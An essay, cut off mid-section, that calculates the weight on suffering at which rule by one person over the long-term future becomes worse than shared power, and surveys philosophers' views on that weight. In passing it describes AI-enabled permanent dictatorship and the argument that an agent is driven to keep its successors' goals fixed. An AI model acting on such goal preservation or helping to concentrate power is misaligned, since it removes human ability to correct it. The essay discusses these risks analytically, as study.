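# How much weight on suffering turns the verdict against concentrated control of the future

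## The question and the terms it needs

Political philosophers have long asked whether people live better under one ruler or under many. Longtermists, who hold that the effects of present choices on future generations matter a great deal morally, ask whether it would be better for one person to rule the whole future or for many people to share power over it. The answer depends partly on facts nobody yet knows, such as how likely a person with unchecked power is to be cruel, and partly on a moral judgement about how bad suffering is compared with how good happiness is.

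Two people who make the same forecasts can disagree about concentrated control solely because they weigh suffering differently. Suppose both think that a single ruler would probably build a rich and happy world but might, with a small probability, build a horrific one, and that shared power would produce something in between. If one of them thinks a unit of suffering is exactly as bad as a unit of happiness is good, she may well prefer the ruler. If the other thinks suffering counts ten times as heavily, the small chance of horror may be enough for him to reject the ruler.

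Writers on advanced AI have recently debated a related question. Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, claimed that the vast majority of humans, including bad actors, would want a flourishing world if they could reflect for long enough ("CEV" is a term for what someone would want after such reflection). One commenter replied that Putin in control of a powerful AI would be worse in expectation than human extinction, and a rebuttal, *many individual cevs are probably quite bad*, followed in May. Habryka was comparing a bad ruler with an empty universe or one shaped by inhuman values, so someone could accept everything he wrote and still think that control shared among many people would be better than control by one.

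### One ruler or many

Concentrated control means that one ruler, either a single person or a small group acting together, makes the decisions that shape the long-term future. An example would be a dictator whom every army and government on Earth obeyed and nobody could remove. Distributed control means that many people or groups with different values each keep real power over the long-term future, as in a world of self-governing states where none could dictate to the rest.

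Rose Hadshar uses nearly the same idea of concentration in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for readers seeking a career that does good. In her scenarios, a handful of people end up making all the important decisions about the future. Nobody is close to that now, though the world is unequal. By her figures, over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, and almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. But more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, no country produces more than a quarter of world GDP, and Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, has revenue equal to only about 0.6% of world GDP. Even a successful coup in the most powerful state would not amount to concentrated control, because no single government makes all the important decisions today.

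### Why the arrangement would last

The comparison assumes that whichever arrangement takes hold will last. A cruel ruler who died after thirty years would do terrible harm, but that harm would barely affect the total over millions of years.

Lasting conditions of this kind also matter for prediction. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, an introduction to preventing suffering on a cosmic scale, calls them "persistent states", meaning that once the world enters one, it stays there for a very long time, if not forever. Most effects of present actions on the far future are too complex to foresee. But if an action makes one persistent state more likely than another, a forecaster only has to predict the relatively near-term effects correctly, because the resulting state will last. The guide concedes that it may still be very hard to tell which persistent states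 would contain more suffering.

80,000 Hours gives three reasons, all involving AI, why concentrated control would persist when past dictatorships have fallen. First, if machines do all the economic and military work, the population has no labour to withhold and no force to exert, so strikes and uprisings lose their power. Second, a government of AI systems could keep acting on a dictator's values indefinitely after the dictator dies. Third, a single global hegemon would have no foreign enemies to bring it down. Even if several powers survived, one of them might use threats to extort permanently binding promises from the others to recognise its regime.

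None of this has happened, and the reasons for expecting it rest on different assumptions. The loss of popular leverage requires only that automation go far enough. The claim about succession requires AI systems whose goals stay fixed for a very long time. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues for expecting this because an agent that judges its plans by its current goals has a strong incentive to make sure its later versions and successors share those goals. If such arguments fail, the question becomes a comparison of only some decades of government, and the history of ordinary dictatorships is a much better guide to it.

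### Harms and benefits of extreme concentration

80,000 Hours expects extreme concentration of power to do harm in two ways, the more obvious of which is tyranny. A democratic government needs much of the population to support its general direction, which usually keeps small groups of extremists from committing mass atrocities. The Khmer Rouge faced no such check and murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. People willing to seize power quite likely have other bad traits, and even a ruler who begins with good intentions loses any incentive to serve everyone else once secure in power.

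Concentration could also produce a future that is tolerable but far worse than it might have been. Most people would have no political power, fewer values and ways of life would survive, and the ruler might impose a present-day moral outlook without ever examining it. If the Romans or the Victorians had fixed their moral outlook for all time, we would still have their blind spots. 80,000 Hours qualifies this last point by noting that a ruler who cared about finding out what is right might reflect more than a world without such a ruler would, though on a narrower range of experience.

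One possible benefit of concentrated control is safety. A sole developer of AI would have no rivals to race against and could take more care. War between great powers would end if one country held all the power, and fewer people would control technologies such as biological weapons. AI might also create so much wealth that powerless people could live better than today's richest do, if the ruler allowed it. A ruler certain of staying in power would have no rational motive to censor speech or torture dissidents, but might still do so out of spite or fanaticism. The person who ended up in charge might even have taken power reluctantly, as the lesser of two evils.

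80,000 Hours does not find the hopeful arguments about life under a ruler especially compelling. It is undecided on the other risks from AI, partly because a contest for total control could make the contestants more reckless. It also puts a fair amount of weight on the common-sense view that handing the future to a few people is wrong, and describes its more specific arguments as brittle.

Tyranny adds suffering to the future, while a narrow or unreflective future mostly lacks happiness it might have had. Giving suffering more weight therefore strengthens the objection from tyranny but adds little to the objection from lost potential.

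### Kinds of ruler

How much suffering a ruler would add depends on what the ruler wants. A malevolent ruler wants some others to suffer, out of sadism, spite or a wish for revenge or punishment, and might keep defeated opponents alive to torture them. An indifferent ruler pursues other ends and neither seeks nor avoids the suffering of others. Such a ruler might staff vast industries with minds in constant pain because they were the cheapest to run. A benevolent ruler uses control to promote the wellbeing of others, for instance by ending disease and then leaving people to live as they choose.

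Indifference can be as dangerous as malice. The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes "agential" risks, where someone intends the harm, from "incidental" ones, where the harm is a side effect of pursuing some large goal. It uses factory farming as an example of the harm that technology and ordinary aims can do together. Meat producers have killed at least 10 billion land animals every year since 1970, and the number had reached about 70 billion a year by 2020, although few of the people who eat the meat want the animals to suffer.

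A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want after learning more, thinking longer and reflecting on their values. For a ruler, this may differ from what they want today. Yudkowsky (2004) introduced the idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with a choice between two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In a clear sense he wants box B, because he would have chosen it had he known where the diamond was.

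In Yudkowsky's harder case, Fred has decided to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. In fact he hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he grew as he hopes to, he would look back on the plan with horror, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. Fred's extrapolated volition may therefore not be malevolent, even though his present wishes are, at least towards Steve.

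Yudkowsky meant the procedure for humankind as a whole, and "coherent" refers to the points on which many people's extrapolated wishes agree. Later writers apply the idea to individuals, and for a sole ruler the gap between present and extrapolated wishes could matter a great deal. But a ruler might not go through the reflection, or might not act on the result.

### Expected value and the weight on suffering

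The expected value of an arrangement is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a hypothetical gamble with a 90% chance of a future worth 100 and a 10% chance of a future worth −500 has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), expected utility theory is the prevailing account of how to pursue one's ends rationally, though it has serious challengers.

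To put a value on an outcome one needs a rate of exchange. The weight on suffering, written *w*, is the number of units of happiness needed to offset one unit of suffering. "Happiness" here covers whatever makes a life go well. If an outcome contains *H* units of happiness and *S* units of suffering, then

value = *H* − *w* × *S*.

At *w* = 1, suffering and happiness count equally (symmetry), so an outcome with 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering is worth 80. At *w* = 5 the same outcome is worth 0, and at *w* = 10 it is worth −100. The break-even weight, *w*\*, is the weight at which two arrangements have equal expected value.

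A suffering-focused view is a moral view that gives reducing suffering more weight than creating happiness, or absolute priority over it. Someone who would refuse to create a thousand happy lives if it meant one life of torment holds such a view. Knutsson and Vinding defend these views in a general introduction and treat being suffering-focused as a matter of degree.

Ord's essay *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* argues against these views and sorts them by strength. On the weakest version, suffering counts for more than happiness at some rate of exchange, and *w* is a finite number above 1. On stronger versions, either happiness counts for nothing or no amount of it can offset certain amounts of suffering. Lexical views hold that no amount of happiness offsets some kinds of suffering, so they give *w* no finite value. For example, someone who thinks no amount of joy makes up for one case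 of prolonged torture cannot name a rate. A fixed rate is the simplest case, but Ord also allows the rate to vary, so that intense suffering might take proportionally more happiness to offset than mild suffering does.

A numerical weight on suffering has no meaning without units. Knutsson (2016) lists what the usual picture of "more weight" requires. Happiness and suffering must lie on one scale with a true zero, so that it makes sense to say there is twice as much of one as of the other. An observer must be able to measure them as facts, without making value judgements. For most uses, the amounts must also be comparable between people. One candidate for the unit is the smallest difference in pleasure or displeasure that a person can notice.

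Ord doubts that suffering and happiness have a natural common unit. If moral importance sets the scale, he points out, then a unit of suffering matters as much as a unit of happiness by definition, and no extra weight is possible. Knutsson answers that the difficulty is just as great for people who claim to weigh the two equally. He suspects that people's values already affect how large they judge suffering or happiness to be. When two people look at the same patient in pain, the one with the "negative" outlook may judge the suffering more severe.

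This is a limited problem for the calculation, because the formula uses only the product of weight and amount. Recording twice as much suffering gives the same total as doubling the weight. But two people's weights of 5 are comparable only if both people would assign the same amount to the same pain.

Extra weight on suffering changes what an outcome is worth, while dislike of risk changes only how a person judges a gamble over outcomes. In the invented gamble, the good future contains 100 units of happiness and the bad one 500 units of suffering. Raising *w*, the weight on suffering, from 1 to 2 lowers the value of the bad future from −500 to −1,000 and the expected value of the gamble from 40 to −10.

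The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk, described in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her book *Risk and Rationality*, gives a similar verdict in a different way. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each improvement on it, multiplied by a function *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. With *w* still at 1 and *r* equal to the square of the probability, the gamble comes to −500 + 0.81 × 600 = −14, although neither future is any worse than before. The break-even calculation uses only the weight on suffering and values every gamble at its plain expected value.

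### What no weight on suffering can settle

Many people reject concentrated control without calculating its outcomes. They object that nobody gave the ruler the right to rule and that everyone else loses any say in decisions that shape their lives. This objection would still apply to a benevolent ruler whose world contained no suffering. The weight on suffering, *w*, would then be multiplied by zero, so it would make no difference whether *w* was 1 or 1,000.

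80,000 Hours notes that some philosophers value justice and political power in themselves, while others value them only for what they bring about, such as protection from tyranny. On the second view, people would have no further need for political power if a benevolent dictator could permanently guarantee high welfare. People who value justice for its own sake could subtract something for injustice from the value of concentrated control, which would change the break-even weight on suffering. How much to subtract is a moral question separate from how much weight to give suffering.

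Others would refuse to weigh legitimacy against outcomes at all, because they see unauthorised rule as a wrong that good results cannot excuse. Some suffering-focused views include a similar prohibition. Knutsson and Vinding describe a principle from the philosopher Ohlsson that forbids benefiting people whose lives are already acceptable if doing so means someone else's death, unbearable suffering or degradation. Someone who accepts either kind of prohibition can agree with the whole calculation and still deny that it determines what anyone may do.

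## Calculating the break-even weight

Calculating the weight on suffering at which concentrated and distributed control tie requires estimates of the happiness and suffering expected under each arrangement. The break-even weight is the difference in expected happiness between the two arrangements divided by the difference in expected suffering.

### The formula

Let h be the expected happiness under an arrangement and s the expected suffering, each averaged over the possible outcomes by probability. Since a single outcome is worth its happiness minus *w* times its suffering, the whole arrangement has

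expected value = h − *w* × s.

This step assumes that the weight on suffering is constant. If the weight varied with the intensity of the suffering, it would have to be applied to the suffering in each outcome before averaging.

Now write C for concentrated control and D for distributed control. The expected value of concentrated control exceeds that of distributed control by

(h_C − *w* × s_C) − (h_D − *w* × s_D) = (h_C − h_D) − *w* × (s_C − s_D).

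On the right, h_C − h_D is the extra happiness that concentrated control brings, and s_C − s_D is the extra suffering. The two arrangements tie when the extra happiness equals *w* times the extra suffering, which happens at

*w*\* = (h_C − h_D) / (s_C − s_D).

The break-even weight is the amount of extra happiness that comes with each extra unit of suffering. If concentrated control would bring 8 more units of happiness and 2 more units of suffering than distributed control, the break-even weight is 4. Someone who thinks 3 units of happiness make up for one of suffering would then choose concentrated control, while someone who thinks it takes 5 would choose distributed control. If the break-even weight were below 1, even someone who weighed happiness and suffering equally would choose distributed control.

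Nobody knows in advance what the ruler will be like, so h_C and s_C are themselves averages over the three kinds of ruler. Let p_B, p_I and p_M be the probabilities that the ruler is benevolent, indifferent or malevolent, adding up to 1. Then

h_C = p_B × h_B + p_I × h_I + p_M × h_M

s_C = p_B × s_B + p_I × s_I + p_M × s_M,

where h_B is the happiness to expect under a benevolent ruler, s_B the suffering, and so on for the others. Distributed control has no single ruler whose character one could sort in this way, so one pair of estimates, h_D and s_D, has to cover it.

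The size of the future affects the result only if one arrangement would support more people than the other, or last longer. If a thousand times as many people would live under each arrangement, all four estimates grow a thousandfold and the ratio stays the same.

### An example with invented numbers

The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic. One unit of happiness is the amount that would exist under a benevolent ruler. The example assumes that a malevolent ruler would cause an equally large amount of suffering, which counts as one unit of suffering.

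| | Probability | Happiness | Suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent ruler | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Indifferent ruler | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Malevolent ruler | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| Distributed control | (not applicable) | 0.4 | 0.02 |

For concentrated control, the averages are

h_C = 0.50 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.545

s_C = 0.50 × 0 + 0.45 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.059.

The break-even weight follows:

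*w*\* = (0.545 − 0.4) / (0.059 − 0.02) = 0.145 / 0.039 ≈ 3.7.

At a weight of 1, concentrated control is worth 0.545 − 0.059 = 0.486 and distributed control is worth 0.4 − 0.02 = 0.38, so concentrated control is clearly better. At a weight of 5, concentrated control falls to 0.25 and distributed control falls only to 0.30, so distributed control is better.

Almost all the expected happiness under concentrated control comes from the benevolent ruler (0.5 of the 0.545 units). Most of the expected suffering comes from the malevolent ruler (0.05 of the 0.059 units), even though that ruler has only a one-in-twenty chance of taking power. The indifferent ruler is nearly as likely as the benevolent one but adds little to either total, because that ruler's world is small and mostly joyless in this example. The estimates for the indifferent ruler would be very different if that ruler ran vast industries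 on the labour of suffering minds.

### Worse than shared power, or worse than nothing

A person can reject concentrated control in favour of shared power without thinking that life under a ruler would be worse than no future at all. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen asks whether and to what extent humanity's continued existence is morally desirable. Answering this means comparing it with an empty future, which has a value of 0 at every weight on suffering because it contains neither happiness nor suffering.

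An arrangement is better than an empty future if its happiness exceeds *w* times its suffering, that is, if *w* is below h / s. In the invented example, concentrated control becomes worse than an empty future when *w* exceeds 0.545 / 0.059, or about 9.2. Distributed control does so when *w* exceeds 0.4 / 0.02 = 20. Together with the break-even weight of 3.7, these thresholds produce four rankings of the two arrangements and an empty future.

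| Weight on suffering | Ranking, best to worst | Values at a sample weight |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.7 | Concentrated, distributed, empty | At 1: 0.486, 0.38, 0 |
| 3.7 to 9.2 | Distributed, concentrated, empty | At 5: 0.30, 0.25, 0 |
| 9.2 to 20 | Distributed, empty, concentrated | At 15: 0.10, 0, −0.34 |
| Above 20 | Empty, distributed, concentrated | At 25: 0, −0.10, −0.93 |

Someone who gives suffering a weight of 5 would oppose letting one ruler control the future, but would prefer that to extinction. At a weight of 15, the same person would prefer extinction to risking such a ruler, but would still think a future of shared power well worth having.

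We can compare a future with an empty one using two ratios that Althaus (2018) proposes in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*. The N-ratio (N for "normative") is how much more important a person thinks it is to reduce bad things than to increase good ones. The E-ratio is how much more good than bad that person expects the future to contain. The more the E-ratio exceeds the N-ratio, the better the future looks and the stronger the case for preventing extinction. For happiness and suffering, the N-ratio is *w* and the E-ratio is h / s.

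Althaus's ratios are not enough to choose between one ruler and many, because they leave out the total amounts of happiness and suffering. In the example, distributed control has the better E-ratio, 20 against 9.2, yet anyone who gives suffering a weight below 3.7 should still prefer the ruler. At those weights, the extra happiness under the ruler outweighs the extra suffering.

Althaus also warns that the ratios depend on what a person counts as good and bad. An ordinary hedonist and a machine whose goal is more paperclips and fewer spam emails could make the same predictions about the future. If both expected a thousand times as much pleasure as suffering and ten times as many spam emails as paperclips, the hedonist's E-ratio would be 1,000 and the machine's 0.1. People who value knowledge or art for its own sake may likewise put different numbers into the formula even if they expect the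 same future.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, compare a future in which humans or their descendants settle space with an empty universe. They find that which is better depends mainly on how much more weight a person gives to preventing bad things than to creating good ones, but also on how one adds up the welfare of different animals. Their rough model extends present-day conditions into space. When they weight each being by its number of neurons, the total is positive because happy humans dominate. When they use the square root of that number, the total is negative because suffering wild animals dominate. The square root narrows the gap between large and small brains, so an animal with a ten-thousandth of a human's neurons counts for a hundredth as much as a human instead of a ten-thousandth.

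So two people could agree on *w* and on which creatures will exist, and still disagree about *h* and *s*. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say they have low confidence in many of their model's assumptions, and that changing them could reverse the sign again.

They also doubt that the universe would stay empty if humanity died out. Extraterrestrials, a later animal civilisation or an uncontrolled AI might settle it instead, and might make it worse than humans would. Extinction would then have a value other than 0, perhaps negative. That would change the thresholds of 9.2 and 20 but leave the break-even weight at 3.7, because the comparison between one ruler and many doesn't involve an empty future.

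### When the weight on suffering matters

The formula gives a usable break-even weight only if the arrangement with more happiness also has more suffering. Otherwise one arrangement is better on both counts, and the division yields a negative weight, which isn't sensible because it would treat suffering as a benefit. The table shows the four possibilities, again comparing each ruler with distributed control at 0.4 units of happiness and 0.02 of suffering.

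| Concentrated control brings | Verdict | Invented example (happiness, suffering) |
|---|---|---|
| More happiness and more suffering | A real trade-off: concentrated control is better below *w*\*, distributed control above it | A ruler of unknown character (0.545, 0.059); *w*\* ≈ 3.7 |
| Less happiness and more suffering | Distributed control is better at every weight | A ruler certain to be malevolent (0, 1) |
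| More happiness and less suffering | Concentrated control is better at every weight | A ruler certain to be benevolent (1, 0) |
| Less happiness and less suffering | The trade-off is reversed: distributed control is better below *w*\*, concentrated control above it | A ruler who leaves most resources unused (0.05, 0.005); *w*\* ≈ 23 |

In this example the trade-off comes entirely from not knowing who will rule. If the ruler were certain to be benevolent, people would choose concentrated control whatever weight they put on suffering, and everyone would reject it if the ruler were certain to be malevolent. A ruler certain to be indifferent would cause as much suffering as distributed control (0.02 units) but produce 0.3 units less happiness. Distributed control would then be better by 0.3 units at any weight, although the formula would require division by zero.

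The reversed trade-off may seem odd, since extra concern for suffering counts in favour of dictatorship. Imagine a ruler who forbids anyone to settle beyond Earth and keeps the population small. Few people are happy because few people exist, and few suffer for the same reason. With 0.05 units of happiness and 0.005 of suffering,

*w*\* = (0.05 − 0.4) / (0.005 − 0.02) = −0.35 / −0.015 ≈ 23.

Above that weight, the ruler's small world is better than the larger world of shared power. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make a related point about settling space. Someone who cares little about creating happy beings would see little gain in settlement, which multiplies suffering along with everything else.

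At a weight of 23, however, both worlds are worse than an empty future. The value of the ruler's world falls below 0 once the weight exceeds 10, and the value of shared power once it exceeds 20, so a person who prefers this ruler at a weight of 25 is choosing the less bad world. The ruler's world is small, but it has only 10 units of happiness per unit of suffering, compared with 20 under shared power. If the ruler also governed more gently, so that suffering fell to 0.001 units, the break-even weight would be about 18, and both worlds would still be slightly better than nothing at that weight.

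### Earlier models of the future's value

Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, adds up the value of the future period by period, for example century by century:

V = the sum over all periods *t* of P(*t*) × N(*t*) × Q(*t*).

P(*t*) is the probability that humanity survives to period *t*. N(*t*) is the expected number of morally relevant beings if it does, and Q(*t*) is the average moral value of their lives during that period. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of reaching a certain century, which would then hold 10 billion beings whose lives are worth 2 units each. That century adds 18 billion units to the total.

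Sittler wanted to replace what he, following Ord, calls the "trivial model", which multiplies the value of humanity reaching its full potential by the chance of avoiding extinction. That model assigns no value to a civilisation that lasts a thousand centuries and then dies out short of its potential. It also cannot represent a tyranny worse than extinction, whereas Q(*t*) can be negative. Sittler suggests this might happen, for example, under a permanently stable global totalitarian regime.

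The break-even formula accounts for survival and population only through h and s, so their effects are easy to miss. Sittler calculates that if the risk of extinction is 1% in every century, humanity can expect to last 99 more centuries. By the same calculation, a ruler who halved the risk would raise that to 199 and so roughly double both the happiness and the suffering under concentrated control. In the invented example, doubling both exactly while leaving distributed control unchanged would raise the break-even weight from 3.7 to about 7. The break-even weight could never pass 9.2, however long the ruler's world lasted, because above that weight the ruler's world is worse than nothing and prolonging it only does harm. Sittler likewise concludes that if most of the future will be bad, making it longer or more populous will usually make things worse.

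Sittler multiplies separate averages for population and quality of life, which works only if the two are independent. He concedes that they may not be, since advanced technology could increase both. For example, if the future is equally likely to contain 100 beings with lives worth +1 each or 10 beings with lives worth −1 each, its expected value is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45, but multiplying the average population (55) by the average quality (0) gives 0. Estimating total happiness and suffering separately for each kind of ruler avoids this mistake when a benevolent ruler would build a more populous world than a cruel one.

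Q(*t*) is also a single net figure. A century with 80 units of happiness and 20 of suffering has the same net total as one with 60 units of happiness and no suffering. At a weight of 5 on suffering, the first century is worth −20 and the second is still worth 60. Sittler defines Q(*t*) as moral value, so a reader could include extra weight on suffering in it, but could not then calculate a break-even weight from V.

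Sittler discusses who will control the future, but only in prose and without comparing one ruler with many. People in control could probably end their own lives, or decline to have descendants, if life became unbearable, so lives not worth living would mostly belong to those without power. Altruistic rulers would probably spare them such lives. Selfish rulers would not care, but how much suffering they caused would depend on whether it was economically efficient. Under concentrated control nearly everyone would be powerless, so much would depend on the ruler's character. Sittler also sees a danger in shared power, because lasting war requires at least two sides with different values.

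Rozendal's (2019) master's thesis, *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, comes closer to the break-even calculation by counting good and bad lives separately. Good lives have more happiness than suffering, bad lives have more suffering than happiness, and each possible future has a number of lives and an average welfare for each group. In one example, six good lives average 1,300 units and four bad lives average −725, for totals of 7,800 and −2,900. With equal weights, this future is worth 4,900. With a weight of 10 on the bad lives' total, it is worth 7,800 − 29,000 = −21,200. It is worth the same as an empty future at a weight of about 2.7.

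If one person gives suffering a weight of 1 and another gives it a weight of 10, they disagree about whether a future is better than extinction when it has between one and ten times as much happiness as suffering. Rozendal calls this range the "disagreement zone". In the invented example, concentrated control falls just inside the zone, with 9.2 times as much happiness as suffering, and distributed control falls outside it, with 20 times as much. Both people would prefer distributed control to extinction, although the person with a weight of 1 would like concentrated control even better.

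Counting by whole lives can hide suffering. Rozendal describes Susan, who lives 75 mostly pleasant years, but a kidnapper tortures her for several weeks in the middle. If her happiness exceeds her suffering when the two count equally, her life counts as good and the torture gets no extra weight. Rozendal uses whole lives for simplicity and does not expect the choice to change the thesis's conclusions much. But it could matter a great deal under a ruler who tormented every subject for a few weeks and otherwise left them content. If we count whole lives, that world might contain no bad ones, whereas s includes every week of torment.

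Rozendal also allows for doubt about the weight by averaging across moral theories as well as possible futures. The result depends on how the theories are scaled against each other. A weight of 10 could mean that suffering counts ten times as much as it does on the equal-weight view, or that happiness counts a tenth as much. The two readings rank futures identically for someone with a settled weight. But a person split evenly between weights of 1 and 10 has an effective weight of 5.5 on the first reading and about 1.8 on the second. The invented example's break-even weight of 3.7 lies between them, so the two readings give opposite verdicts in that example.

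The thesis mentions totalitarian regimes as a danger but does not compare one ruler with shared power. It gives no estimates for the actual future. It also sets aside lexical views, which Rozendal finds uninteresting for the question of extinction because they would favour an empty future over any population. But lexical views don't clearly favour either one ruler or many, because someone who thinks no happiness can offset torture would choose whichever arrangement was likely to contain less torture.

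Rozendal also warns that an expected value can be "fragile", meaning that a little new evidence could easily turn it from positive to negative. In one of the thesis's thought experiments, someone must choose between two hospital wards for a friend in a coma. Doctors in one ward cure their patients, while doctors in the other torture them as test subjects for the rest of their lives. The only clue is that a staff member in Ward A is a vegetarian, which might suggest a conscience. This favours Ward A very slightly, and any further fact could reverse the choice. Rozendal thinks our knowledge of the long-term future is about as limited, but still recommends acting on the best available estimate because doing nothing is also a choice.

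## What weights on suffering people defend

In the invented example, concentrated control was the better choice at any weight on suffering below about 3.7. People defend weights on both sides of that number. Some count suffering and happiness equally, some give suffering somewhat or vastly more weight, and some think no amount of happiness could make up for the worst suffering.

### Equal weight

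Classical utilitarians want the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, which puts *w* at 1. According to Knutsson (2016), the classical utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö thinks we could in principle count the smallest increments of pleasure and displeasure that people perceive, then add and subtract them across individuals.

One argument for keeping the weight on suffering at 1 relies on the judgement of the person having the experience. In a passage quoted in Tomasik (2015), *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, Ord compares extra weight on suffering to telling people that mushrooms are bad for them because you dislike mushrooms. If Anna finds that an hour of some pain and an hour of some pleasure exactly cancel out, an observer who calls the exchange a loss is substituting his tastes for hers.

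An observer with a weight of 1 could still accept that a pain and a pleasure can differ in size. If Anna needed three hours of the pleasure to make up for one of the pain, the pain would be three times as large on her own scale.

Tomasik objects that how a person weighs pain against pleasure can change while the pain lasts. Someone who agreed in the morning to be tortured for a large reward may, under torture, be willing to give up every future pleasure to make it stop. Defenders of equal weight can reply that such moments are a bad guide to value, just as an addict's choices are. Conversely, a person in ecstasy might accept endless later suffering for a few more minutes of pleasure. Tomasik grants this. He thinks there is no impartial way to decide which moment to trust, and he sides with the person in agony. Someone else could side with the calm person who made the bargain, though calm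 people are often poor at imagining agony.

### A moderate extra weight

Mathison (2018) argues in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy, that pain is worse for a person than equally intense pleasure is good. Suppose listening to a favourite rapper and stubbing a toe are equally intense. On Mathison's view, having both experiences would leave a person worse off than having neither, whereas on a symmetrical view they would cancel out.

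The weight may also grow with intensity. One possibility Mathison considers is that each further step of suffering does more harm than the one before. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) points out that psychologists have described something similar in how people react to good and bad events. If this is right, a mild pleasure might almost offset a mild headache, but bliss would not offset agony.

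A sceptic can object to the words "equally intense". Knutsson quotes the philosopher Thomas Hurka on an objector who thinks that no psychological fact makes a pain more intense than a pleasure. On this view, calling the pain more intense just means that it is more bad than the pleasure is good. A pain is then by definition as bad as an equally intense pleasure is good, so Mathison's claim can't be true.

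One possible answer is to define intensity by the choices of the people who have the experiences. A pain and a pleasure are equally intense if a person who has an hour of each feels that the whole was neutral. An observer who still gives the pain more moral weight is overruling that person, and Ord's complaint about mushrooms applies. Caviola and colleagues see no contradiction in this, because moral judgements often depart from what the affected people want. For instance, a utilitarian who cared only about pleasant experience would put an unwilling person into a machine that supplied it.

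### Large finite weights

One can also think that happiness can offset torture, but only in large amounts, perhaps 1,000 hours of bliss for one hour of equally intense pain. In Reducing Suffering's *Utilitarian Exchange Rates* (2014), an anonymous author calls such rates "negative leaning" and suggests two ways to arrive at one. You might find that you would accept only a little suffering in your own life in return for a lot of happiness. Or you might suspect that you are too cheerful when you imagine such trades, and correct for that.

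One objection to any finite weight is that it still implies that we should cause torture when the reward is big enough. At a weight of 1,000, one hour of extreme suffering is worth causing for 1,001 equally intense hours of happiness, and a long future could supply many more than that. The anonymous author accepts this implication but points out that the happiness required may be enormous. A second reply is that refusing may be wiser in many cases, because each exception could make other people readier to cause intense suffering. This reply doesn't help in cases without such side effects.

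A weight of 100 on suffering would turn the invented example firmly against concentrated control. Concentrated control would be worth 0.545 − 5.9, or about −5.4, and distributed control 0.4 − 2, or −1.6. Both would be worse than an empty future.

### Lexical views

In *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, Vinding gives absolute priority to preventing suffering so bad that the sufferer, in that moment, thinks nothing could outweigh it. He says classical utilitarians usually assume that enough happiness could outweigh any instance of suffering, and that to his knowledge Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick never argued for this assumption.

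Vinding gives the everyday example of two children and a roller coaster. One would love the ride and the other would find it very unpleasant. Either both ride or both stay behind, where they would be perfectly content. He thinks common sense favours the child who doesn't want to go, and that many people would say the same however many other children wanted to ride. He argues that if avoiding a few unpleasant minutes can take priority in this way, avoiding extreme suffering has a far stronger claim to priority.

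Tomasik imagines you alone in a room with a button that would create one tortured mind and two blissful ones, with the torture and the bliss roughly equal in strength. He finds it obvious that you shouldn't press it, and suspects that at least half of people would agree, though he hadn't surveyed anyone. Refusing shows only that your weight on suffering is above 2. To support a lexical view, you would have to keep refusing however many blissful minds the button would create. Some people might also refuse because they don't want to create the tortured mind themselves, whatever they think of the result.

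Ord objects that lexical views require a boundary between two almost identical levels of pain, where the higher level counts as infinitely worse than the lower. Tomasik answers that the boundary could lie where the sufferer stops consenting. In his example, someone enduring pain for a later reward can press "Continue" or "Stop". At some intensity she presses "Stop", and from that intensity on, nothing can compensate for the pain.

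This explains why the boundary is where it is, but not why only suffering should have one. Someone in extreme bliss might also refuse to give it up for anything, and by the same logic that bliss would justify any amount of suffering. Tomasik admits that this position is coherent and says he rejects it because his moral intuitions favour the sufferer. Vinding adds that we can reasonably doubt whether such bliss exists, whereas people certainly experience comparable suffering.

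Vinding calls suffering "black" if the sufferer thinks nothing could outweigh it and "red" if it is intense but falls short of that. He also accepts that, in theory, a split second of black suffering is worse than red suffering of any duration, which many readers will find hard to believe. In practice, he expects long periods of intense suffering to become unbearable at some point, so he would try to prevent both kinds.

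These views are forms of negative utilitarianism, and Ord writes that, to his knowledge, no mainstream philosopher has ever supported negative utilitarianism. Knutsson complains that Ord's essay makes strong claims without caveats and without pointing readers to published work that challenges them. Having few supporters would be only weak evidence against these views, because the arguments are so unsettled.

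Someone with a lexical view has no break-even weight to calculate. They compare only the expected amounts of unbearable suffering, unless the two are exactly equal. In the invented example, suppose all the suffering under a malevolent ruler is unbearable and none of the suffering under other rulers is. Suppose also that the 0.02 units under distributed control are unbearable, perhaps because some states keep slaves whom their neighbours can't free. Concentrated control then has an expected 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 units of unbearable suffering, compared with 0.02 under distributed control, so distributed control is better on this view.

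If the chance of a malevolent ruler falls from 5% to 1%, concentrated control has an expected 0.01 units, less than the 0.02 under shared power. The lexical view then favours the ruler, even if the ruler's world would be joyless and the world of shared power otherwise splendid. People who hold lexical views therefore have no general reason to prefer shared power. Their choice depends on how likely torture is, and on what scale, when one person could order it everywhere compared with when nobody could forbid it everywhere.

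### Trades and the testimony of sufferers

People can start to put a number on *w* by considering choices about their own lives. The anonymous *Utilitarian Exchange Rates* finds this approach attractive, on the view that there is no deep reason to treat your own future experiences differently from anyone else's. *Tradeoffs between good and bad parts of lives*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the example of someone who would accept one day of torture in exchange for ten extra happy years.

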